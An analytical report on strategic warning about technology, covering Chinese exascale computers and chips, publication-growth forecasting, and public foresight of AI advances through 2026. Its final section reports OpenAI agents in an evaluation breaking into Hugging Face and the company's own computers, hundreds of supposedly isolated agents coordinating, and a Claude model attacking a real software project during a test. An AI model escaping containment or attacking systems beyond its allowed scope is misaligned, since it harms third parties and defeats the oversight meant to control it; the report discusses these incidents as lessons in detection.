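An *exascale* computer performs at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, or one exaflop. The Top500, the best-known ranking of the fastest machines, comes out twice a year. Entry is voluntary, and operators run and submit their own results on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of linear equations.

According to Flanders-China's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, Chinese state media reported in 2018 that the country had finished three exascale prototypes. In October 2021 a trade publication, relying on an unnamed source, reported that two full-size machines had passed the threshold. The following month David Kahaner, who runs a group that follows Asian technology, gave more detail at a supercomputing conference. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* compares the figures:

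| Machine | October report: peak / sustained exaflops | Kahaner: peak / sustained exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight | about 1.3 / 1.05 | about 1.3 / 1.05 |
| Tianhe-3 | about 1.3 / 1.05 | 1.7 / 1.3 |

The two accounts agree on OceanLight, though they may have come from the same people. Research papers provided better evidence. A Chinese team reported simulating a quantum circuit on OceanLight at 1.2 exaflops, and won a major prize for the work at the same conference. A paper reporting such a result has to describe the processors and how the work was divided among them, so other specialists can check whether the claimed speed is plausible. The simulation used numbers with about 7 significant digits, but the Top500's test, Linpack, requires about 16, so the paper did not prove that OceanLight would pass it. The evidence for Tianhe-3 was thinner.

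Neither machine appeared in the ranking. An American computer, Frontier, took first place in May 2022 as the first official exascale machine. Jack Dongarra, who introduced Linpack, told the South China Morning Post that he had received no benchmark runs from either Chinese machine (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). A specialist quoted by Flanders-China said the Chinese had not run the test, but the source of the October report said they had run it on OceanLight in March 2021.

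Anyone who relied on the ranking alone would have concluded that China had no exascale computer. The missing entries were weak evidence for that conclusion, because the United States was already restricting sales to Chinese supercomputing centres, which gave their operators an obvious reason to avoid publicity. Specialists who read the papers did detect the machines, and the 2018 announcements had given them about three years' strategic warning. The papers did not establish how much electricity the machines used, how reliably they ran, or what other work they did.

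### A chip in a Bitcoin miner

In July 2022 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining machine. In this kind of *teardown*, analysts remove a chip's packaging, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it under an electron microscope and measure the spacing of its parts. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, appeared to have made the machine's chip with 7-nanometre technology, although American export controls had denied SMIC the most advanced equipment.

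"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not a particular measurement, so it was debatable whether SMIC's chip qualified. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that one of the chip's three key spacings was larger than in the 10-nanometre process of the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the other two were the same. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found similarities with TSMC's 7-nanometre chips and kept the label. Regardless of the label, the chip was denser than any TechInsights had seen from SMIC before.

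The teardown could not show how many such chips SMIC was making or its *yield*, the share of chips that work. If a silicon wafer holds 500 chips, the factory gets 50 working chips at a yield of 10 per cent and 400 at 80 per cent, so each working chip costs eight times as much at the lower yield. But the factory sells only working chips, so finding one in a shop is equally likely at either yield, and the likelihood ratio between the two yields is 1.

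A mining chip is also relatively easy to make, because it consists mostly of copies of one small circuit, with little memory, and the maker can switch off faulty copies. The mining chip was therefore only modest evidence that SMIC could make a good phone processor.

Specialists had known for some time that the chip was coming. SMIC discussed the process publicly in early 2020 and announced a finished design with a partner later that year, according to Appuals' *China's SMIC is allegedly copying TSMC's technology*. The chips had been shipping since July 2021, a year before the teardown. Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* says that informed people in the industry fully expected the chip.

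Many officials were nevertheless surprised in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. As with DeepSeek's R1 model, the surprise depended on the audience. The chip industry had heeded the warning, but those officials had left it unread in the 13 months since the teardown. In September, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said there was no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. That was a fair account of what a teardown can prove. But every phone contained one of the processors, so sales soon showed the minimum number SMIC must have made. Sales still did not reveal the yield, because a company with government support can afford to throw many chips away.

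In a 2024 teardown, TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, which shows why an analyst should not assume that a Chinese company's chip came from a Chinese factory. In December 2025 it found that SMIC had made another Huawei phone processor with a denser process, though that process was still behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

### Reports on Chinese lithography in 2026

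How advanced a chip SMIC can make depends largely on its *lithography* machines, which use light to print patterns on silicon. The best machines China can legally buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light shone through a film of water, a method called immersion. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips with these machines by printing each layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints finer patterns in fewer passes, but only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

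In July 2026 *The Information* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was producing immersion DUV machines and would deliver the first ones to SMIC and two other chipmakers that year. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), the report relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturer. ASML's shares fell by more than 7 per cent, but investors were reacting to the same report.

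The article's headline contrasts the news with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which did not expect commercial-scale Chinese production until the mid-2030s. But *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) calls this a move towards limited deployment, and *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. The forecast may still prove too cautious, but such a small target is only weak evidence against it.

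James also describes a Chinese EUV prototype that had produced no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source. The company said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. The news passed through three other outlets before reaching the Ukrainian article *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (InternetUA, 2026), whose introduction called the exhibit a prototype EUV system. Besides a light source, such a system needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) was more careful.

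| Claim | Public evidence | Quality | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips | Repeated teardowns of products on sale | Strong | Yield and cost |
| A Shanghai company is producing immersion DUV machines | Two unnamed people, then articles repeating them | Moderate | The maker's name, and any independent test |
| China has an EUV prototype | Press reports, with no chips to examine | Weak to moderate | Whether it can print a usable chip |
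| Langdao Silex has an EUV light source | A public exhibit and the maker's own statements | Moderate for its existence, weak for its performance | Power and stability |

The DUV report deserves more weight than its anonymous sources alone would justify, because it names three customers and a delivery date. If no machine has reached any of the three customers by early 2027, analysts should lower their estimate. Teardowns will be less useful here, since a finished chip is unlikely to show who built the machine that printed it.

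### Plans and objects compared

| Case | Main evidence | What it supported | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet cybernetics | Party programme, speeches, research papers | Soviet leaders and scientists were interested, and the theory was good | Whether factories could build the machines |
| Fifth Generation | A published ten-year plan | Japan would fund the research | Whether it would work, and whether anyone would buy the result |
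| Chinese exascale computers | Papers with measured performance, conference talks | OceanLight could run at about an exaflop | Reliability and other uses |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre chip | A teardown | SMIC could make at least some dense chips | Volume and yield |

The Chinese evidence supported narrower conclusions, which held up. Physical objects can also mislead readers who generalise from them. In 1955 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a Soviet "electronic brain" equalled the best in America. The machine was good, but by the end of 1970 the Soviet Union had built only 32 units of the BESM-6, the most powerful computer in the same series.

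Evidence from finished products also comes late. The teardown came a year after SMIC's chips began shipping, whereas SMIC's own statements came more than a year before shipping began. Those statements were more useful than the Fifth Generation plan because they concerned a specific process, a named partner and a design ready for the factory. An analyst who ignored all announcements would have lost two years' notice of the chip, and would have done better to treat them as a reason to start looking for one to buy.

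## Finding emerging technologies by counting and modelling publications

An announcement like SMIC's helps only if someone reads it, and nobody can read everything. Scopus, a large database of research, lists about 2.9 million papers from 2018 alone. US intelligence and the US Navy have therefore supported work on software that searches the whole literature for subjects about to grow quickly. Unlike the nuclear monitoring projects described earlier, this software needs no starting list of worrying topics, so it could in principle find a danger that no analyst had thought of. In practice it mostly finds subjects that are attracting more papers, and these may not be dangerous or even real.

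### From millions of papers to a shortlist

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect papers and patents, with their dates, authors, abstracts and references. Patent applications typically become public about 18 months after filing, so even the newest data describe older work.
2. Group the documents by subject. One way is to put together papers that cite each other. Another is to compare their words. Chase, Serpa and colleagues (2022), a team that included Navy researchers, used a method that treats a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.
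3. Measure how fast each group is growing. Chase and colleagues borrowed an equation from chemistry in which the rate of change is proportional to the amount present. A topic that grew from 100 papers to 120 in one year would reach 144 the next.
4. Predict which groups will expand, using features that came before growth in the past.
5. Send the top candidates to specialists, who read the papers and judge whether anything in them matters.

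Mistakes in the second step affect all the later ones. If the software splits a new subject in two, each half may look too small to notice. If it merges the new subject with an old one, the combined total may hide the new subject's growth.

### FUSE and the storm forecast

In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). According to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery* (2011), the programme aimed to assess emerging technology continuously and automatically from public information. According to IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program*, the existing process was slow and relied heavily on experts, and analysts seldom checked its results systematically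 against real events. FUSE ran through 2017, covered papers and patents in English and Chinese, and sought forecasts two to five years ahead.

The programme's first manager, Dewey Murdick, later said that the main difficulty was deciding what counted as success. Some tests compared the software's rankings with expert opinion, and others with how often a technical term appeared in later papers. Small numbers made growth hard to interpret, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled, but the increase may not be meaningful.

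The programme eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting, the *critical success index*:

critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The index leaves out correct predictions that nothing will happen, because a forecaster who never predicts a storm is right on most days. Suppose forecasters predict 50 of 100 major storms three days ahead, miss the other 50, and predict another 100 that never come. Their index is 50 / (50 + 50 + 100), or 25 per cent. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes this as roughly the state of the art for such storms, and 25 per cent became the threshold for research forecasts too.

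The comparison makes research forecasts look a little better than they should. Storm forecasts predict what people care about and can be checked within days, while growth forecasts predict a number of papers and take years to check.

### A test on all of science

Klavans and colleagues tried the method on 38.7 million documents, which they sorted by citation into 91,726 research communities. They used data up to 2014 to predict which communities would grow exceptionally by 2017. They counted growth as exceptional if a community's share of all publications rose by more than 8 per cent a year from its previous peak. Total publications were growing by about 2 per cent a year, so a community that peaked at 100 papers in 2014 needed about 134 in 2017. Many subjects grow that much in three years without a breakthrough.

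They ranked the communities with a weighted score:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × recency + 0.100 × change in references + 0.113 × top journals

Stage is higher if the community's share peaked more recently, and recency is higher if its papers are newer. The third term is higher if the community cites newer work than it used to, and the fourth is the number of its papers in 250 leading journals. Each term is in standard deviations from the average. The table gives the results for five of the nine fields and includes only communities with at least 20 papers in 2014.

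| Field | Communities | Grew exceptionally | Share of flags that were right | Share of growing communities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42.1% | 62.2% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Politics, law, economics and management | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the storm standard. Across all nine, about 530 of the 1,490 flags were correct, or 35 per cent. Since 3.8 per cent of the communities grew exceptionally, the method's flags were correct about nine times as often as random picks would have been.

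A fairer comparison is with a simple rule that flags every community whose share of publications is currently at its highest. In the 2013 data, this rule would have flagged 5,397 communities, including 967 of the 1,177 growing ones. Its critical success index is 17 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for the full score in 2014. The full score improves on the simple rule, though much of its skill comes from the tendency of growing subjects to keep growing.

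Two choices in the test favoured the method. The team set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, which a real forecaster would not know. It also fitted the weights partly to the same 2014 forecasts that it then scored. Neither problem is likely to explain most of the result, because four weights fitted to more than 160,000 cases are unlikely to perform well by coincidence. When the team included communities with fewer than 20 papers, the index fell below 25 per cent in every year. This is a more serious limitation for early warning, because new technologies usually start in communities of that size.

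The team also published forecasts from 2018 data. Their top ten for artificial intelligence included generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes fake images and another tries to spot them. This community already had 964 papers in 2018, four years after the first paper on the subject. A specialist would have heard of it without the software, but an official who divides a budget among dozens of fields might not have.

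*Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides indicators for 20,747 communities. Boyack and Klavans raised their accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6 by choosing separate indicators for each of 26 fields and smoothing them over time.

### Georgetown's version

Murdick took the approach to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he was working by the time of the 2020 paper. CSET has used growth forecasts to identify the AI subjects it expects to be most active. Its Emerging Technology Observatory also runs a public Map of Science, which sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, according to the observatory's *Documentation*. About 5 per cent of the clusters, or roughly 4,600, have a forecast of extreme growth. That is far too many for a small group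 of experts to read.

The developers have changed how they group articles and how they predict growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that they added text similarity because clusters based only on citations sometimes contained articles on very different themes. They also replaced the older statistical model with a simple neural network. The Observatory's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports "huge gains in predictive power" from this change, but says the older model was better at explaining its results. Those explanations matter to the expert who receives a flagged cluster. With the older model's weighted score, she could see that the cluster ranked highly because, say, its papers were very recent, and could check whether there was a mundane reason for that.

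### Why most alarms would be wrong

Exceptional growth is fairly common, but important new dangers are much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 research clusters matter. A detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Clusters that matter | Clusters that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |

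Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are right, or about 7 per cent. If the software detected all 100 important clusters, that share would rise only to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to about 44 per cent.

This detector is also much better than anything the growth studies have demonstrated. Those studies measured how well software predicts the number of papers, and no one has shown that the communities the software flags are the ones that matter.

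### Polywater

In the early 1960s the Soviet physicist Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water inside very narrow quartz tubes and found that it seemed thicker than ordinary water and harder to freeze. Few people outside the Soviet Union paid attention until 1969, when four American scientists confirmed the finding in *Science* and suggested that the water molecules had joined into a polymer. Journalists worried about a "polywater gap" with the Soviet Union.

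Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on the subject between 1962 and 1974:

| Year | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 18 | 20 | 55 | 132 | 129 | 56 | 13 | 5 |

The substance did not exist. The samples were ordinary water with impurities in it, as nearly everyone accepted by 1973.

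At the end of 1968, a forecaster would have seen that polywater was a small subject with mostly recent papers and its highest publication count so far. A forecast of exceptional growth would have counted as correct, because publications rose more than sixfold by 1971. The same forecast two years later would have been a false alarm, because publications fell by nine-tenths by 1973. Polywater did not exist in either case, so a method can predict publications correctly and still mislead anyone who wants to know about a technology.

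Ackermann looked for features that set polywater and cold fusion apart from normal science. He found a sudden rise and fall in authors and papers, and possibly the involvement of several disciplines. But genuine discoveries such as high-temperature superconductors also begin with an exciting paper and a rush of researchers, and he did not compare the two failures with such successes. An analyst in the second year of a boom therefore can't use these features to judge whether the discovery is genuine until the number of authors and papers has fallen.

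A refutation also adds one to the count, just as a supporting paper does. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories found that his own sweat had an infrared spectrum much like polywater's, which suggested that the polywater samples were contaminated. Someone deciding whether to fund polywater research would have learned more from that comparison than from the number of papers published.

### The Soviet book behind stealth aircraft

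In 1962, the year of Fedyakin's first papers on the strange water, another Soviet physicist published a book that attracted far less attention but was far more important. In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, Ufimtsev (1962) worked out how waves scatter from the edges of objects. Aircraft designers needed this to calculate how strongly a given shape reflects radar, because existing theory did not fully cover edges.

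A stealth aircraft has to reflect extremely little radar energy. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so cutting the range at which radar can detect an aircraft by a factor of 10 means cutting its reflection by a factor of 10,000. Reductions that large are hard to achieve if designers can't calculate how changing an aircraft's shape changes its reflection.

The US Air Force translated the book into English in 1971. In the best-known version of the story, Denys Overholser of Lockheed found this forgotten work and took it to his boss, Ben Rich, who later wrote that "only a nerd's nerd would have waded through it". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*, Overholser then wrote a program called Echo 1, which calculated the reflection from shapes made of flat panels. This is why the F-117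 attack aircraft has flat, angled surfaces.

Ufimtsev's book was less forgotten than this version suggests, since at least one group of specialists knew enough about it to want it in English. Hankins notes in *#BookReview*, a review of Peter Westwick's history of stealth, that engineers at Lockheed's rival Northrop had asked for the translation. Westwick also gives Northrop particular credit, writing in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that American teams recognised the theory as a major breakthrough, "especially at Northrop" (Westwick, 2021).

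Growth forecasting would almost certainly have missed it, because a single Russian book is not a growing community and old, quiet subjects rarely revive. In Klavans and colleagues' 2013 data, 13,150 of the larger communities had peaked more than five years earlier, and only four of them went on to grow exceptionally. A good growth model will therefore not predict exceptional growth in such subjects, and it will nearly always be right. The book's success also might not have produced a burst of papers, because the Pentagon raised stealth to its highest level of secrecy in 1976, so even a perfect forecast of publications could have missed the book's importance.

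The Soviet Union had the most to fear from stealth, and it got a public warning. Westwick reports that the Soviets had learned of the programme by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, by reading American trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. This was good strategic warning, six years before the F-117 first flew, but public sources were much less useful for judging performance. Published estimates of the radar reflection of a later stealth aircraft, the B-2 bomber, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre.

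### Forecasts by language models

Counting papers ignores most of their content, but language models can process the text. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested whether language models and neuroscientists could tell a paper's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right 81 per cent of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

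Wen and colleagues set a more practical test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They gave language models pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in experiments. A model trained for the task, which could also search for related papers, was right 77 per cent of the time. On questions about language processing it scored 64 per cent, against 49 per cent for human experts. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, did no better than chance without the special training, but general-purpose models have improved a great deal since that test in mid-2025.

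Such tests are valid only if the model's training data did not include the outcomes being predicted. Wen and colleagues therefore used papers published after their model's training data ended. Klavans and colleagues did not fully exclude later information, because they grouped some older papers using citations from later ones.

Choosing correctly between two equally likely options 77 per cent of the time corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3. Evidence of that strength is valuable to a laboratory deciding which experiment to run next, but it would help little in a search of 100,000 clusters for 100 that matter, because it would raise the probability that a given cluster matters only from 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

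Other researchers try to predict topics. Marwitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract concepts from materials science abstracts, then trained a second model to predict which concepts would appear together for the first time. A related approach is to look for papers that combine ideas in a way that seemed improbable at publication but later became routine. This approach is closer to what a monitor needs because it could pick out a lone paper like Ufimtsev's. But nobody can tell at publication whether an improbable combination will become routine or prove to be a mistake, as polywater did.

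### Are the tools only meant to guide experts?

Developers can fairly reply that these tools are meant to direct experts' attention and should not be judged as warning systems. FUSE was supposed to alert analysts to areas that deserved further exploration. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, likewise use data to select clusters and then give them to subject experts.

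Expert review works well for removing false alarms. If experts reviewed the 1,079 flagged clusters in the example above, recognised 90 per cent of the important ones and wrongly accepted 5 per cent of the others, the final list would contain 72 important clusters and about 50 unimportant ones. The list would then be 59 per cent correct. At half a day per cluster, the review would take one person over two years, which a government could easily staff.

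The calculation assumes that the experts judge the papers' content for themselves. If they are impressed by the same rush of papers that triggered the flag, they add much less. In 1970 many capable scientists were working on polywater, and some of them would have said enthusiastically that the subject was important. A chemist from outside the field who asked about the purity of the samples would have been more useful.

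The reply is much weaker for misses, because an expert who sees only the flagged clusters never sees the important ones that the method failed to flag. Adding a random sample of unflagged clusters would hardly help, since only about one in 5,000 of them matters in the example. The test on old data suggested earlier for nuclear monitoring would be more informative, using discoveries that specialists now consider important.

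Agencies could also let experts direct the search. Northrop's engineers got Ufimtsev's book because they asked for it and the Air Force had translators who could accept the request.

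## What outsiders could see of AI advances before they were announced

Counting papers works only if researchers publish, and the leading AI companies now make many of their advances with unreleased internal models. Outsiders had months of notice before the best-known AI surprises of 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 they had only general warnings and learned of two dangerous incidents afterward.

### DeepSeek

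On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. A week earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on many reasoning tasks. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

DeepSeek had been publishing its progress for a year. In May 2024 it released a model called V2, along with a paper describing how it worked. The model used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on each piece of text. This made V2 cheap to run, and DeepSeek charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices within weeks. In November DeepSeek opened a preview of its reasoning model to the public, and the newsletter ChinaTalk ran a translated interview with its founder under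 a headline describing the company as the leader in China's AI race.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December and reported that the final training run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, remarked on the tiny budget the same day. The figure had been public for 32 days when it alarmed investors. Specialists had taken notice, but investors and much of the US policy community had not read the report, although it was free, in English and being discussed by well-known people.

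Many of those who finally noticed DeepSeek's training cost figure misunderstood it. Commentators compared it with American companies' entire budgets, although DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and trial runs. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, wrote that week that one of his company's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek's saving roughly matched the usual fall in costs. By that June, Nvidia's shares had reached a new record.

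### OpenAI's o1

A *reasoning model* works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Much of the groundwork had already been published. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which a second model graded each step of a solution. The system solved 78 per cent of a sample of contest problems by picking the best-graded of many attempts.

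On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported, based on leaks, that some OpenAI staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough because it could solve school-level mathematics problems. Two days later Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about language models, argued from published papers that Q* probably combined grading of individual reasoning steps with a search through many branching lines of reasoning. He was right about the direction but probably wrong about the details. DeepSeek later reported that, in developing R1, it had found both techniques disappointing and that rewarding correct final answers had worked better.

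In July 2024 Reuters described the project again under a new name, Strawberry. On 10 September *The Information* reported that it would be released within two weeks, and OpenAI released it two days later. This was tactical warning, but it depended on insiders leaking confidential information. Rumours were also unreliable. An anonymous letter circulated after the first Reuters story claimed that OpenAI's system had broken a widely used cipher, but no evidence has ever supported the claim.

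None of this evidence showed how well the method would work. On a demanding American school contest, OpenAI's previous model had solved 12 per cent of the problems, while the full version of o1 solved 74 per cent. The public still could not use the full version until December, and the preview scored about 45 per cent.

### The 2025 Olympiad

In early 2022 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded different estimates of the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's was 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's was at least 16 per cent. Both estimates looked low after 25 July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's problems, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days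 on some of them.

After a large conference in January 2025, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that AI had made significant progress on mathematics competition problems and that his colleagues were frightened of what would come next. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a score of 35, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both used general language models that worked in ordinary prose within the contest's time limits. Forecasters who had followed the 2024 result had good strategic warning of a gold medal, though many expected it to come from a specialised system.

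In the same week, MathArena, a project that tests public models on new contests, gave several of them the 2025 problems. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. An outsider who relied on that test would have badly underestimated the internal models. But two researchers in California, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, soon got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by making it repeatedly check and correct its own work. Part of the apparent gap between internal and released models therefore existed because outsiders were not using the released ones as well as they could.

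### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition offers up to three alternatives. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, the worst-case running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT grows by at least some fixed factor greater than one with each extra variable.

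Researchers relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. In October 2026 internal models at two companies refuted it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| September | An internal OpenAI system settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow | Yes, that month |
| 5 October | Two researchers publish record-breaking algorithms for two other old problems, using an Anthropic model's idea | Yes |
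| 6 October | OpenAI releases solutions to 372 open problems | Yes |
| 16 October | An internal Claude model finds the core of a faster 3-SAT algorithm | No |
| 25 October | Date on OpenAI's manuscript refuting the hypothesis | No |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces its refutation, and Anthropic follows | Yes |

The date of 16 October comes from Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). (The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*.) Anthropic adds that the model worked without human input and produced 14 million tokens, or pieces of text. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) places OpenAI's announcement before Anthropic's paper. The paper's page is timestamped 05:12 UTC on 27 October, which was still Monday evening in California, and AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) also dates both companies'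 announcements to that Monday. Anthropic therefore kept its result secret for ten days. OpenAI's period of secrecy can't be calculated, because the date on a manuscript shows only the latest day the discovery could have happened.

Research on 3-SAT gave no hint that the hypothesis would be refuted. In August the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* recorded a best method whose running time grew about 1.307-fold with each added variable. For 100 variables that means roughly 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every combination. Two researchers had improved this record in July, but only in distant decimal places. Fortnow had written in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that no one could be fully confident in assumptions such as the stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely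 to disprove them soon. His forecast was sensible and held for ten years.

The evidence about AI was much stronger. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that by 7 October OpenAI's model had solved just under 10 per cent of the problems it tried. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added on his blog that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, at an average of about three hours each (Aaronson 2026). The two algorithms of 5 October also overturned conjectures that were about 50 years old, so a reader already knew that AI could find fast methods where specialists had believed none existed.

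If such a reader had listed 20 comparably famous questions and given each an independent 9 per cent chance of being solved at the next attempt, the chance of at least one being solved would have been 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent. The reader would still have strongly expected any particular question to remain unsolved. Even 9 per cent may be too high, because the remaining questions were probably harder than those already solved. The reader had about three weeks' strategic warning that more conjectures would be solved, but the hypothesis itself counts as a miss.

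Experienced observers were surprised throughout. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens described one result in the October release as something he had thought "complete science fiction", even though OpenAI had announced the release weeks in advance. Although Aaronson was following the subject closely, he learned of the refutation from students who came to his office. By November Fortnow had stopped predicting what AI would prove next, as he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

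People understood the result quickly once they saw it. Two researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later. The result has no immediate practical effect. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every combination on any input that could fit in a computer.

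### Two results on one day, twice

Four weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI again released results on the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on 23 November, and that OpenAI released its own later that day. If each company had picked a day at random from the same month, their dates would have matched about one time in 30, and matched twice in a row about one time in 900.

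The companies are therefore probably reacting to each other. One may hold a finished result until its rival publishes, or it may put its model to work only after hearing the news, which is possible when a proof takes hours. Anthropic's dated record rules out the second explanation for 3-SAT. Either way, publication dates depend more on publicity decisions than on research progress, so they are a poor guide for outsiders judging which company is ahead.

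A few outsiders do hear about results early. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI asked experts to act as "shepherds" for its October results, organising groups to understand them and advising on how to release them. Anthropic had given its ideas for the 5 October algorithms to two researchers, who wrote them up. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, the group studying a physics result chose to hold back the model's text and write its own account. Everyone else then knew that the result existed but could not examine it.

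### Two incidents in July 2026

Dangerous conduct by AI systems becomes public later than AI advances do, and in less detail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated afterwards and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Only OpenAI and Hugging Face held the records needed to notice the break-in as it happened, so one of them almost certainly detected it first.

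The public knew by August at the latest that agents had escaped containment. In mid-September, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) listed such escapes among the old prophecies that had come true. Some details came out later. By November OpenAI had said that five agents had also got into its own research computers on 19 July, which no outsider could have discovered.

The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test and could see only what reached the project, while the institute had the full record. The institute published its investigation in October, about three months after the test, and said that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own assessment that month.

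Open sources had given strategic warning of this sort of conduct. In September 2024, 22 months before the break-in, OpenAI's safety report on o1 described a cybersecurity test that had malfunctioned, in which the model went outside its intended target and got the answer anyway. A careful reader could have concluded that more capable agents would sometimes leave their test environments, but not that hundreds would do so together in July 2026.

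### Do the companies publish less?

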